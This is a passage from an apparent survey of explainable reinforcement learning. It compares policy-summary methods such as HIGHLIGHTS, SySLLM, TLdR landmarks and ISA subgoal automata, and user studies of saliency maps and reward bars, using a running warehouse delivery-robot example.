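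Their task was CartPole, and their first graph described each state with ten simple statements, such as "the pole is falling left". The pole often fell when the graph chose the actions. The researchers concluded that the network had learned that a leaning pole can be stable while the cart is moving, which the statements couldn't express. They added two statements to cover this and repeated the test with 105 trained networks.

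| What chose the actions | Runs that reached 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Network | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, at random | 72.95% |
| Network or random action, at random | 5.54% |

The graph's actions evidently worked well with the network's, since mixing in random actions instead ruined the result. But the graph failed more often than the network between about steps 25 and 50, which the researchers attribute to situations where the pole was far from upright. Two policies with almost the same success rate can therefore behave differently in an emergency.

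The test would also show that the robot graph is faulty. Because the graph puts both junction situations in one group, a robot following it would always take the same aisle and earn an average return of 2 or 3, compared with the original robot's 4.

### Summaries written by a language model

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces clips with text. Its program, SySLLM, turns each observation and action into a sentence, then asks a language model to describe the agent's strategy from the resulting log. If the log is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries. Because the wording varies between attempts, the program generates several versions and picks one whose similarity to the others is typical.

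Experts watched videos of eight agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts' judgements supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. Some of SySLLM's claims were false, including a statement that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path, which all the experts rejected.

Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study of 192 people, and 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text summaries. In a separate task, participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent. They did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and the difference between the two was not significant, although readers of the text were more confident about one of the three agents.

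An explanation that makes people more confident but no more accurate is a reason for caution. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent turned at seemingly random corners. The language model was given only the log, without Q-values or any other part of the agent's computation, so any such reason was an inference. The text could wrongly give the battery as the reason for the delivery robot's detour.

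### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, a separate summary of each may not show how they cooperate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises teams in which each agent acts on its own observations. It uses a Hasse diagram, whose arrows show the order of tasks only where the recordings establish it.

Suppose robot A fetches a parcel and then helps to lift a shelf, while robot B sweeps an aisle and then helps with the same shelf. The program builds the diagram in three steps:

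1. It goes through A's tasks and draws an arrow from "fetch parcel" to "lift shelf".
2. It goes through B's tasks, adds "sweep aisle" with an arrow to the existing "lift shelf" node, and adds B's name to that node.
3. It deletes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

The finished diagram shows that both robots lift the shelf after the fetching and sweeping are done. It has no arrow between those two tasks because neither robot's record shows which happened first.

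In a simulated warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, these diagrams had 20 nodes, while separate policy graphs for the robots had 1,274 in total. The comparison favors the diagrams because each covers one episode, while the graphs cover 100. In a search-and-rescue task, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so a single diagram may not be typical.

Twenty people answered questions about which robots do which tasks and in what order. They got an average of 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with policy graphs, a significant difference. They saw the diagrams' content as tables, ordering rules and the three most frequent plans, so the result is stronger evidence for the information in the diagrams than for the drawings themselves. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

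Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to questions such as "When do these robots do this task?", using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. In a study with 21 people, these answers led to significantly more correct predictions than answers without the uncertain conditions. But the answers can become vague, as in the warehouse, where the program found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

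### Cost and effect on performance

Making a summary from recordings doesn't change the agent's return. Most of the work is collecting the recordings and preparing labels or descriptions. CAPS uses at most 500 recorded steps, and Boggess and colleagues processed 100 episodes in under a second. Amir and Amir note that HIGHLIGHTS can also collect scenes during training without additional work.

### Rare events, ordinary behaviour and missing reasons

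A summary can't include something that never happened in the recordings. If a fault occurs on one trip in 1,000, a sample of 50 trips has only a 5% chance of containing it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 3,000. If the owner already suspects a problem, creating that situation in a simulator is quicker. Rachum and colleagues describe ASQ-IT, a tool that searches existing recordings for scenes that start and end the way a user specifies, so it can't find events that were never recorded.

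Some faults are common but have little effect on any single decision. For example, HIGHLIGHTS would give a low score to each scene in which the music recommender picks its most-played song, and would probably leave out all of these scenes.

High-stakes scenes can also give a false impression of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the short aisle were clear on only one trip in ten. HIGHLIGHTS would still rank clear-aisle scenes higher, so the viewer might conclude that the robot usually takes the short aisle, although it takes the long one nine times out of ten. Amir and colleagues recommend stating how often each situation occurs, which would correct this impression.

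The same preference can hide differences between agents. The robot that wrongly estimates the collision risk at 10% enters the occupied aisle. Its score for that scene is 4 − 2 = 2, so its one-scene summary also shows the clear aisle and looks exactly like the safe robot's.

Even with the right scenes, viewers have to infer the agent's reasons. A clip of the detour doesn't show which part of the scene the robot responded to or how it weighs time against safety. Some researchers therefore combine clips with other explanations, such as reward bars.

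## Can a policy be summarised as a sequence of subgoals?

A list of subgoals can summarise a policy by naming the main stages and leaving out the actions between them. For the delivery robot, the subgoals could be collecting the parcel, reaching the junction and arriving at the drop-off point. A few clips or a graph of grouped states may also contain these stages, but they don't mark which ones every delivery goes through.

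TLdR extracts a sequence of subgoals from a trained policy. ISA learns a diagram of subgoals while the agent is training and uses it to help the agent learn.

### Landmarks of a task and of a policy

*TLdR* (Temporal Abstraction Through Landmark Recognition; Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarises policies for tasks with one starting state, a goal and a cost for each action. It is meant for people who may know little about the task, and it works on bad policies as well as good ones.

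In one example, a digital assistant plans a trip from a user's home to a flight. The full policy has many branches for delays and traffic, but the summary has five steps: the station, the shuttle stop, the airport, gate 10 and boarding. The user can then ask about a step, for example what would happen if they avoided the shuttle.

TLdR describes each state by the facts that are true in it, such as "the robot has the parcel". A task landmark is a fact that becomes true on every possible route to the goal. A policy landmark only has to become true on every route that a particular policy can take. Every task landmark is therefore also a policy landmark, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, being in a taxi is a landmark of a policy that always uses one, but not of the task if the traveller could take a bus instead.

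For the robot's best policy, the landmarks are the parcel, the junction and the drop-off point. Neither aisle is a landmark, because the robot takes each on only half its trips. The definition also allows a combined landmark, "in the long aisle or in the short aisle", but the program built by Sreedharan and colleagues looks only for single facts. They prove that combined landmarks can cover every state a policy reaches, but a summary that did so would be about as long as the policy.

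### Turning the policy into a planning problem

TLdR converts the policy into a classical planning problem so that it can use existing programs for finding landmarks. In classical planning, the result of every action is certain. Each action has conditions that must be true beforehand, facts that it makes true (its adds) and facts that it makes false (its deletes).

It creates one planning action for each state the policy can reach. The action's conditions are the facts of that state. The action adds every new fact that could result from what the agent does there, under any random outcome. It deletes nothing, so a fact stays true once it becomes true.

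| State under the robot's policy | Facts added |
|---|---|
| At the shelf | Has the parcel |
| At the shelf, has the parcel | At the junction, short aisle occupied, short aisle clear |
| At the junction, has the parcel, short aisle occupied | In the long aisle |
| At the junction, has the parcel, short aisle clear | In the short aisle |
| In the long aisle, has the parcel | At the drop-off point |
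| In the short aisle, has the parcel | At the drop-off point |

After the second action, the short aisle counts as both occupied and clear, which is impossible in the warehouse. A plan can therefore continue through either aisle. The landmark program looks for facts that every plan has as a condition. Both plans need the parcel and the junction, but only one needs the long aisle, so the program leaves that aisle out.

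### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem establishes soundness, meaning that every landmark the program finds in this simplified problem is a real policy landmark and any order it finds between two landmarks is correct. Removing the deletes can only make more plans possible, so every real route still has a matching plan. A fact that all the plans need must therefore also occur on all the real routes.

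However, the extra plans can make the program miss a landmark. Suppose the robot starts at the junction beside a clear short aisle and has to fetch the parcel and return, and every route back goes through a gate. Without deletes, "at the junction" and "short aisle clear" stay true from the start, so as soon as the robot has the parcel, the program treats it as already back at the junction. The gate then seems unnecessary, so the summary omits it.

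The second theorem, on completeness, applies to a larger version of the planning problem. That version has a separate action for each possible outcome, keeps the deletes and requires every fact absent from a state to be false. Each plan then corresponds to one real route, so every single-fact policy landmark is also a landmark of the planning problem. A program still has to find them all, and most established landmark programs ignore deletes, so they could miss the gate here too.

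Sreedharan and colleagues used the smaller version in their tests. Readers can rely on the subgoals in such a summary, but it may omit others.

Both versions need a known model of the task and a list of every state the policy can reach, with the action it takes in each. This is manageable for a warehouse map with a few thousand states, but nobody could list all the images a robot's camera might record. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest combining TLdR with Topin and Veloso's state grouping, but the guarantees would then apply to the grouped model, which might not match the real task.

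### How short the summaries are

Sreedharan and colleagues ran TLdR on four standard planning domains from international competitions, with four or five problems from each. The table gives the averages and leaves out facts that belong to the start or the goal.

| Domain | Task landmarks | Policy landmarks | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
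| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |

The difference is greatest in Triangle Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre while crossing a road network. No single fact between the start and the goal is necessary for the task, so a summary made of task landmarks would be empty. The policy commits the car to passing through certain places, so these appear in the policy's summary.

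In Exploding Blocksworld, the agent stacks blocks that may explode, and nothing can be placed on a block that has exploded. For one problem with 10 blocks and a goal of five facts, the policy had 362 reachable states. Its summary showed the order in which the policy achieved the five facts, which the goal doesn't specify.

A short summary is not necessarily a good one, and these figures don't measure how much of the policy a reader could work out from a summary. Tireworld's summaries average fewer than two landmarks, so they can't contain much detail.

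### Which subgoals people choose

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people would choose landmarks as subgoals. They recruited 30 people online for a travel scenario and 30 for a parcel delivery scenario. Participants saw a diagram of the policy without probabilities or rewards, then picked four facts from a list of 13 as subgoals for a summary. The list included six landmarks in the travel scenario and five in the delivery scenario.

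The researchers excluded everyone who got a factual question about the policy wrong, which left 41 participants and 164 choices. Participants chose landmarks 125 times (76.2%). Random choices would have been landmarks about 46% of the time in the travel scenario and 38% in the delivery scenario, and the preference for landmarks was statistically significant in both.

This supports the idea that landmarks resemble the subgoals people would choose themselves. It doesn't show that a list of landmarks helps people predict what the agent will do, because participants had already seen the whole policy and nobody asked them to make predictions. The exclusions also removed almost a third of the participants, who had trouble understanding the diagram and may be the people who most need a summary.

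### Choices that a list of landmarks leaves out

Landmarks describe what a policy's routes have in common, so they leave out decisions that depend on the situation. The table compares four policies for the robot.

| Policy | Landmarks | Average return from the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Long aisle if the short one is occupied, otherwise short | Parcel, junction, drop-off | 4 |
| Short aisle if it is occupied, otherwise long | Parcel, junction, drop-off | 1 |
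| Always the short aisle | Parcel, junction, short aisle, drop-off | 3 |
| Always the long aisle | Parcel, junction, long aisle, drop-off | 2 |

The best and worst policies have the same summary. An owner could learn from the summary that the robot doesn't always use the same aisle, but not whether it chooses the aisle sensibly.

TLdR can recover the missing choice, but only if the user knows to ask for more detail about the junction. The program lists the states in which a landmark first becomes true, the user picks one, and the program finds new landmarks between that state and the next subgoal. For the junction, the list would contain "short aisle occupied" and "short aisle clear". Picking the first would add the long aisle to the best policy's summary and the short aisle to the worst policy's.

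*Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) deals with the problem by sorting recorded runs into strategies, then looking for landmarks shared by all the runs in each group. The robot's recordings might fall into detours and direct trips, each with its own aisle as a landmark. This method works from recordings instead of a list of all reachable states, but a state that appears in every recorded run may not be necessary. If the robot happened to pass the same charging point on 20 recorded trips, the charging point would look like a landmark even if other routes avoided it.

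A summary can also omit failures. TLdR's landmarks apply only to routes that reach the goal, and the method needs just one such route. If a collision ended the delivery, a robot that crashed on 15% of its trips could have the same landmarks as one that never crashed, so the user would also need the success rate.

The list is also not a set of instructions. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025), which uses landmarks to guide a planning program, warns that reaching one landmark can make later ones impossible to reach. For example, a traveller could take a slow route to the airport and arrive after the gate has closed. The original policy avoids this problem because it takes every state into account, but someone following only the list might not avoid it.

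The opposite problem arises when a task involves little chance. If every action has only one possible result, the policy follows a single route and every fact on that route is a landmark. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with task landmarks for these tasks and adding policy landmarks only on request. They also note that users need different facts. An engineer may want to know a planetary rover's fuel levels, while a geologist wants to know which samples it collects.

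### ISA: learning the subgoals during training

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) presents ISA, a method to help agents learn tasks with several stages. Its subgoal automaton is a diagram in which nodes are stages and arrows are labelled with the events that move the agent to the next stage. Two special nodes stand for success and unrecoverable failure.

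One of their tasks takes place in a small grid of rooms. The agent has to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on a decoration, which would break. It receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The learned automaton has four nodes and five arrows:

| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Coffee, but not the office | Has coffee |
| Start | Coffee and the office in the same place | Success |
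| Start | Decoration, but no coffee | Failure |
| Has coffee | Office | Success |
| Has coffee | Decoration, but not the office | Failure |

Some of these conditions only ensure that no event fits two arrows. For example, "but no coffee" has no practical meaning in the third row, because the coffee and a decoration are never in the same place. A reader who doesn't know this might look for a reason for the condition.

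The agent observes only its position, which doesn't show whether it has already collected the coffee. The automaton supplies this missing memory. ISA builds it as follows:

1. Start with an automaton that has no arrows.
2. Let the agent act, record the named events it meets and follow them through the automaton.
3. Check whether the automaton's node matches what has happened. A mismatch is a counterexample. It occurs if the agent succeeds or fails for good without the automaton reaching the corresponding node, or if the automaton reaches one of these nodes while the task is still going on.
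4. Add the record of events to the saved counterexamples and search for the smallest automaton that fits them all. If none exists with the current number of nodes, add a node and search again.
5. Continue training with the new automaton.

The search uses ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, which looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples. In practice, ISA does not run ILASP until the agent has reached the goal once.

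Suppose the robot learned its deliveries in this way. On its first successful trip, it would record the parcel, the junction, an aisle and the drop-off point. ILASP might then produce an automaton with a single arrow, labelled "drop-off". If the robot later reached the drop-off point without a parcel, it would receive no reward, and that trip would be a counterexample. After enough corrections, the automaton would have two steps, the parcel and then the drop-off. The junction would not appear, although every trip passes through it, because it isn't needed to recognise a completed delivery.

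Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this process can produce only a finite number of new automata if a correct one is among those ILASP can consider.

### Returns with learned and handcrafted automata

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tried two ways for an agent to use the automaton. The first method trains a separate policy for each arrow, and a controller chooses which arrow to pursue. This can give a lower return than the best policy, because the agent may go to the nearest coffee when another is closer to the office. The second, QRM, trains one policy for each node and always takes the action that looks best for the whole task. It converges to the best policy when values are stored in a table.

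When a new automaton is introduced, QRM has to start learning again from scratch, while the other method keeps its policies for individual arrows and relearns only how to choose between them. In one run of the coffee task, a new automaton was introduced after about 300 episodes, and QRM took longer to recover than the other method.

The automaton can also speed up training by giving the agent a small extra reward for moving closer to success. The extra reward for going from node u to node u′ is

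F(u, u′) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where Φ is the number of nodes minus the distance to success. This doesn't change which policy is best, but the choice of distance affects how quickly the agent finds it. In the coffee task, the shortest path from the start to success has one arrow, for grids where the coffee and the office share a place. Measured this way, the start is no further from success than "has coffee", so with γ = 0.99, fetching the coffee earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. With the longest path, the start is two arrows away and fetching the coffee earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. Agents generally learned faster with the longest path.

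In most tasks, agents with learned automata eventually collected about as much reward as agents with handcrafted ones, although some took longer. The gap was larger in the hardest tasks, partly because the researchers counted a run's reward as zero if ILASP ran out of time. These comparisons show that ISA can replace drawing an automaton by hand, but they don't measure how much an agent gains from having an automaton.

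### The cost of finding an automaton

ILASP had a two-hour limit for each search. The table shows the average total search time for six tasks, counting only the runs in which ILASP finished. Each task had 20 runs.

| Task | Nodes | Counterexamples | Time | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 8.7 | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Coffee and mail | 6 | 29.0 | 19 s | 0 |
| Visit four places in order | 6 | 54.9 | 163 s | 0 |
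| Get gold | 6 | 30.6 | 61 s | 0 |
| Make an axe | 7 | 46.6 | 50 min | 4 |
| Get a gem | 8 | 116.8 | 103 min | 9 |

Computation time rises steeply for automata with more than six nodes. A person can still read an eight-node diagram, so for these tasks the computation becomes impractical before the diagram becomes too large to read.

Irrelevant events also make the automaton harder to learn. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that ILASP needed 46% fewer examples and 92% less time when given only the events that mattered for the coffee-and-mail task. But a designer who can pick out the relevant events already knows much of what the automaton is supposed to reveal.

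The search for the smallest automaton can also produce a wrong diagram. In one grid, the agent couldn't reach the office without passing the coffee first, so ILASP found an automaton with a single arrow, "office". This automaton fits everything that happened in that grid but omits the coffee step. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduced this risk by training on 50 or more random grids. Eliminating the risk would require examples of event sequences that can't occur, and the agent would have to learn which ones those are.

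### Does ISA summarise the policy?

The two methods produce similar lists of subgoals from very different information.

| | TLdR | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | After the policy is finished | During training |
| What it needs | A model of the task and a list of reachable states and actions | Named events and a way to detect them |
| What it describes | Facts on every successful route of one policy | Events that separate success from failure in the task |
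| Result for the robot | Parcel, junction, drop-off | Parcel, drop-off |
| Effect on the return | None | Can raise or lower it, because it changes the training |

If the owner retrained the robot to always take the short aisle, TLdR's summary would gain a landmark. ISA's automaton could stay the same, since a delivery still consists of a parcel and a drop-off. It would also stay the same if the robot entered the short aisle only when someone was standing there. A collision doesn't end the delivery here, so the automaton would not include collisions.

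A subgoal automaton learned by ISA mainly describes the task rather than the agent's own policy, which is a strong reason not to count ISA as policy summarisation in the strict sense. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues don't present it as an explanation method. They contrast it with work by Koul and colleagues, who convert a trained neural network's policy into a diagram of states for people to interpret.

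There is still a case for including ISA in a broader sense, because the agent uses the automaton to choose its actions. For example, the "has parcel" stage determines which of the robot's policies is active. In the version with a controller, an observer can also see which arrow the agent is pursuing, so "it is trying to reach the drop-off point" would be a faithful statement. It wouldn't be for QRM, because QRM's policies don't pursue any particular arrow.

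An ISA automaton is therefore best read as a description of the task's stages that also shows which one the agent is in. The owner needs another method to explain choices within a stage, such as which aisle to take.

### Learning automata with less information

ISA's automata are closely related to reward machines, which add a reward to each step between stages. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which covers learning these machines when the environment is noisy, describes each node as a record of how far the agent has advanced towards the goal. Noise can also make explanations wrong. If a robot mistook an empty box for its parcel, for example, it would move to the wrong stage and the diagram would mislead its owner.

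In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to remove the need for named events. Their method uses the states an agent passes through and how it acts, but no rewards, events or stages. They work out which recordings are sufficient to recover the reward machine, and the program can request longer ones where necessary. Because it starts from an agent's behaviour, this approach is closer to explaining an existing agent than ISA is. So far they have demonstrated it in small grid worlds. Someone would also have to interpret the stages it finds, because the program doesn't name them.

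### Logical rules for an agent's actions

ILASP, the same rule-learning program, can also describe the choices that a subgoal automaton leaves out. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find rules that reproduce a trained agent's actions. A person first defines the terms that the rules may use. Each recorded decision then becomes an example of a situation in which the rules should select the agent's action and not the other available actions. ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that fits these examples.

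Two rules would be enough for the robot: take the long aisle if a person is in the short one, and otherwise take the short aisle. A decision tree would show the same policy. Like a tree made from recordings, the rules could mistakenly test the battery level.

Logical rules have an advantage over ordinary decision trees when a situation contains many similar objects. Veronese and colleagues trained an agent to drive a car across a junction with up to 14 other vehicles. A rule can refer to any vehicle crossing within a certain distance, while a decision tree would need separate tests for each vehicle. The rules they obtained show that the car adjusts its speed mainly according to its distance from crossing vehicles, and accelerates only if none is in the way.

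They also propose measures of how well the rules describe the agent. The activation rate of an action is

(times the agent took the action and the rules gave it) / (times the agent took the action).

A low rate for one action shows that the rules describe that part of the policy badly, which an average over all actions could hide. But a high rate doesn't prove the rules are accurate, because the measure ignores cases where the rules give an action the agent didn't take. Rules that always allowed both aisles would score 100% for each. ILASP penalises such rules during learning, but the activation rate on new recordings would not reveal them. A fair test would also count how often the rules give the wrong action.

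Further measures compare the rules learned at different points in training, or from different agents. Veronese and colleagues applied them to the driving task, a warehouse where robots cooperate, and a game between opponents. They report that the measures detected changes, not visible in the overall return, in how agents handled particular actions. Extracting the rules doesn't affect the agent's return.

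## Do these explanations help people understand and use agents?

An activation rate measures how well a set of rules matches an agent, but finding out whether readers can use those rules takes experiments with people. Gyevnar and Towers want such experiments to measure actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. They note that question wording and the choice of participants can affect people's ratings.

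Researchers use several measures, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Question about the robot |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Which aisle will it take now? |
| Identifying goals or priorities | Does its reward put more weight on time or on collisions? |
| Choosing the better agent | Which of two robots should make the deliveries? |
| Finding a fault | When does it take the wrong aisle? |
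| Team return | How much reward do the robot and a supervisor collect together? |
| Satisfaction and trust | Does the owner like the explanation and rely on the robot? |

Gyevnar and Towers also list drawbacks of the objective measures. People can sometimes guess the next action, and testing whether they recognise a goal requires several agents trained with different rewards. Some explanations give away the answer, for example in a sentence that names the next action.

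### Working out the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. The researchers showed 100 people recruited online a scene with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation:

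- a video of what the agent did in a similar scene (53.0% correct)
- a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps (34.9%)
- a sentence describing the agent's next action (28.7%)
- a SARFA saliency map (22.5%).

Guessing would give 25%. Even the best participant got only 9 of the 16 questions right.

The result for expected rewards depends mostly on one goal. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and they got it right about half the time. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing.

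With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from those the network uses. A map that highlights a ghost also doesn't show whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing it or running away.

The video did best, but it also let people watch the agent play. No group watched ordinary recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how much choosing a similar scene helped.

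Septon and colleagues asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. After screening, 127 people took part in a study of driving agents and 159 in a study of Ms. Pac-Man agents. They saw scenes chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

In both studies, people with reward bars identified the agents' priorities significantly more often. HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped significantly only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without the bars. Combining the two was not significantly better than using bars with random scenes, although it may help when two priorities are close. The table shows how often people correctly assessed one driving agent, which received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

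| Scenes | With reward bars | Without reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 55% | 26% |
| Random | 44% | 18% |

The difference between 55% and 44% is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, since a chart of expected rewards comes close to answering a question about rewards. Another difference was that people with bars saw still images, while the others saw videos.

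### Predicting the next action

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues showed a simple strategy game to 124 people who had never taken an AI course. At each of 14 decision points, an agent controlling a tank had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. Along with the agent's action, one group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither.

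No group predicted best throughout, and none improved as the game went on. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People without explanations could apply a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy, which could be enough at these points. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

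Milani and colleagues call the mental effort a task requires its cognitive load. In this experiment, maps and bars together imposed more load than the sum of their separate loads. At every decision point, having both added more time than maps alone and bars alone added in total.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen bars also scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), but the benefit of the maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086). The explanations helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict what it would do.

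In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues also found that saliency maps of important objects were only as helpful as plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do. The causal explanations of Madumal and colleagues did improve predictions in StarCraft II, so prediction tests can show a benefit.

### Choosing the better agent

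In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps make scene summaries more useful. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one with the game's normal reward, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty of 100 for being eaten by a ghost.

The 133 participants, in four groups of 33 or 34, watched summaries made up of five short clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the clips for two groups, and the other two saw random clips. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps laid over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf.

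The choice of scenes mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips picked the important objects more accurately and were more satisfied than people who saw random clips. When the clips had no maps, they also chose the better agent significantly more often.

None of the differences between groups with and without maps was statistically significant. But written descriptions tended to be best when people saw both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and maps, and maps tended to improve the choice of agent among people who saw random clips.

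Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Moving highlights may also be hard to follow in a video, which is why Septon and colleagues later used still images for their reward bars.

### Finding a fault

Saliency maps did better when the agent's fault was using the wrong part of the image. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout. One had learned to rely on pixels that revealed an expert's next move, so it would fail without them. After watching ordinary video, 68% of the students thought this agent mainly used the ball, but when saliency maps were added to the same video, 68% said it used the revealing pixels.

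The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone saw the ordinary video first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. The fault was also artificial and easy to see on a saliency map. Even so, the contrast with Ms. Pac-Man makes sense, because a map can show that an agent uses certain pixels much more easily than it can show why the agent plays as it does.

In the strategy game, reward bars revealed a different kind of fault. The agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even though it never attacked them when it had another choice. It had learned these values with decomposed SARSA, whose estimates reflect the random attacks the agent made during training. About half of the 124 participants saw the reward bars, but only eight of them noticed the fault. None of the participants without the bars noticed it.

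### Deciding when to take over

Suppose the delivery robot wrongly estimates the collision risk as 10%, so it always takes the short aisle and averages a return of 3. A supervisor can take over at the junction and choose the correct aisle, but each intervention subtracts 0.5 from the return.

| When the supervisor takes over | Average team return |
|---|---|
| Never | 3 |
| On every trip | 3.5 |
| Only when the short aisle is occupied | 3.75 |

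A useful explanation would lead the supervisor to intervene only when the aisle is occupied. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) design policy summaries for this purpose in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. The supervisor studies the summary in advance because there may be no time to read an explanation while the agent is moving.

Their program looks for the five recorded episodes that best allow a reader to predict the rest of the agent's behaviour. It uses a classifier in place of the reader:

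1. Train the classifier on the states and actions in a possible summary.
2. Use it to predict the agent's actions in episodes outside the summary.
3. Score the summary by the average of log P(a | s), where P(a | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the action the agent took.
4. Combine episodes from high-scoring summaries, add some new random summaries, and repeat.

Menkes and colleagues built a motorway agent that drove well in three of the four lanes. In the leftmost lane, it always took the same action, either accelerating or slowing down. They showed 160 people either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary of this agent. Participants then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. In the five pairs with a correct answer, people who had seen the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

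This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only part of the real task. Nobody actually took control of the car, so the researchers didn't measure the team's return. Participants also had to choose one scene from every pair in which they would take over, so they couldn't choose not to intervene at all. Since everyone saw a summary, the experiment doesn't show how much better a good summary is than none.

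In an earlier pilot study, people didn't always interpret summaries the same way as the classifier. When a summary contained a collision, participants tended to match it with other scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes.

### Why ratings can mislead

Towers and colleagues collected both ratings and answers, so readers can compare how well people thought they understood each explanation with how well they actually understood it.

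| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Understanding, rated from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar scene | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People rated the next-action sentence and the video almost the same, but got about half as many answers right with the sentence. They rated expected rewards lowest, although their answers with that explanation were the second most accurate. With the video, confident answers were right more often than neutral ones.

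The next-action sentence was likely rated highly because it is easy to understand. "Ms. Pac-Man moves left" is so clear that a reader may not notice that it does not include the goal. Most people who rate an explanation cannot check it against the agent, so they have to judge it by qualities they can see, such as clarity and detail.

People can also understand an agent better without being more satisfied with the explanation. In the studies by Septon and colleagues, reward bars made people more accurate than video summaries did, but not more confident or satisfied. Satisfaction ratings do sometimes agree with accuracy, as in the study by Huber and colleagues, where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved both. Ratings also help show whether people would be willing to use an explanation.

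Trust is harder to interpret because more trust is not always better. Suppose the faulty robot's owner reads, "It took the short aisle because that saves four steps." This is true and sounds sensible, so the owner may trust the robot more when they should trust it less. For this reason, Huber and colleagues checked whether participants chose the higher-scoring agent, instead of asking how much they trusted an agent. They treat this choice as a measure of appropriate trust.

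### Faithful but useless, helpful but false

Suppose the delivery robot has learned to avoid yellow vests instead of people, and everyone who works in the warehouse wears one. After a detour, its owner could receive either of these explanations:

- "The long aisle's Q-value was 2 and the short aisle's was 0." This is exactly what the robot computed, but it doesn't help the owner predict which aisle the robot will take once the person has left.
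- "The robot avoids people." This is false, but it lets the owner predict every trip correctly until a visitor without a vest stands in the aisle.

Someone relying on the false explanation would predict every action correctly in a test that used only ordinary trips. A prediction test can show that an explanation is false only if it includes a situation where the false reason and the true one lead to different actions.

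Testing fidelity without human participants doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the experimenter uses the removal test that Cheng and colleagues describe and edits the person out of the robot's camera image, the robot always takes the short aisle and its average return falls from 4 to 3. Scrambling the battery reading leaves the return at 4. A saliency map that marks the person therefore passes the test, and a map that marks the battery fails.

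But removing the person also removes the vest. The test shows that this part of the image matters, but it doesn't establish that the robot avoids people. Atrey and colleagues found that most of the published claims about saliency maps they reviewed also went beyond the evidence.

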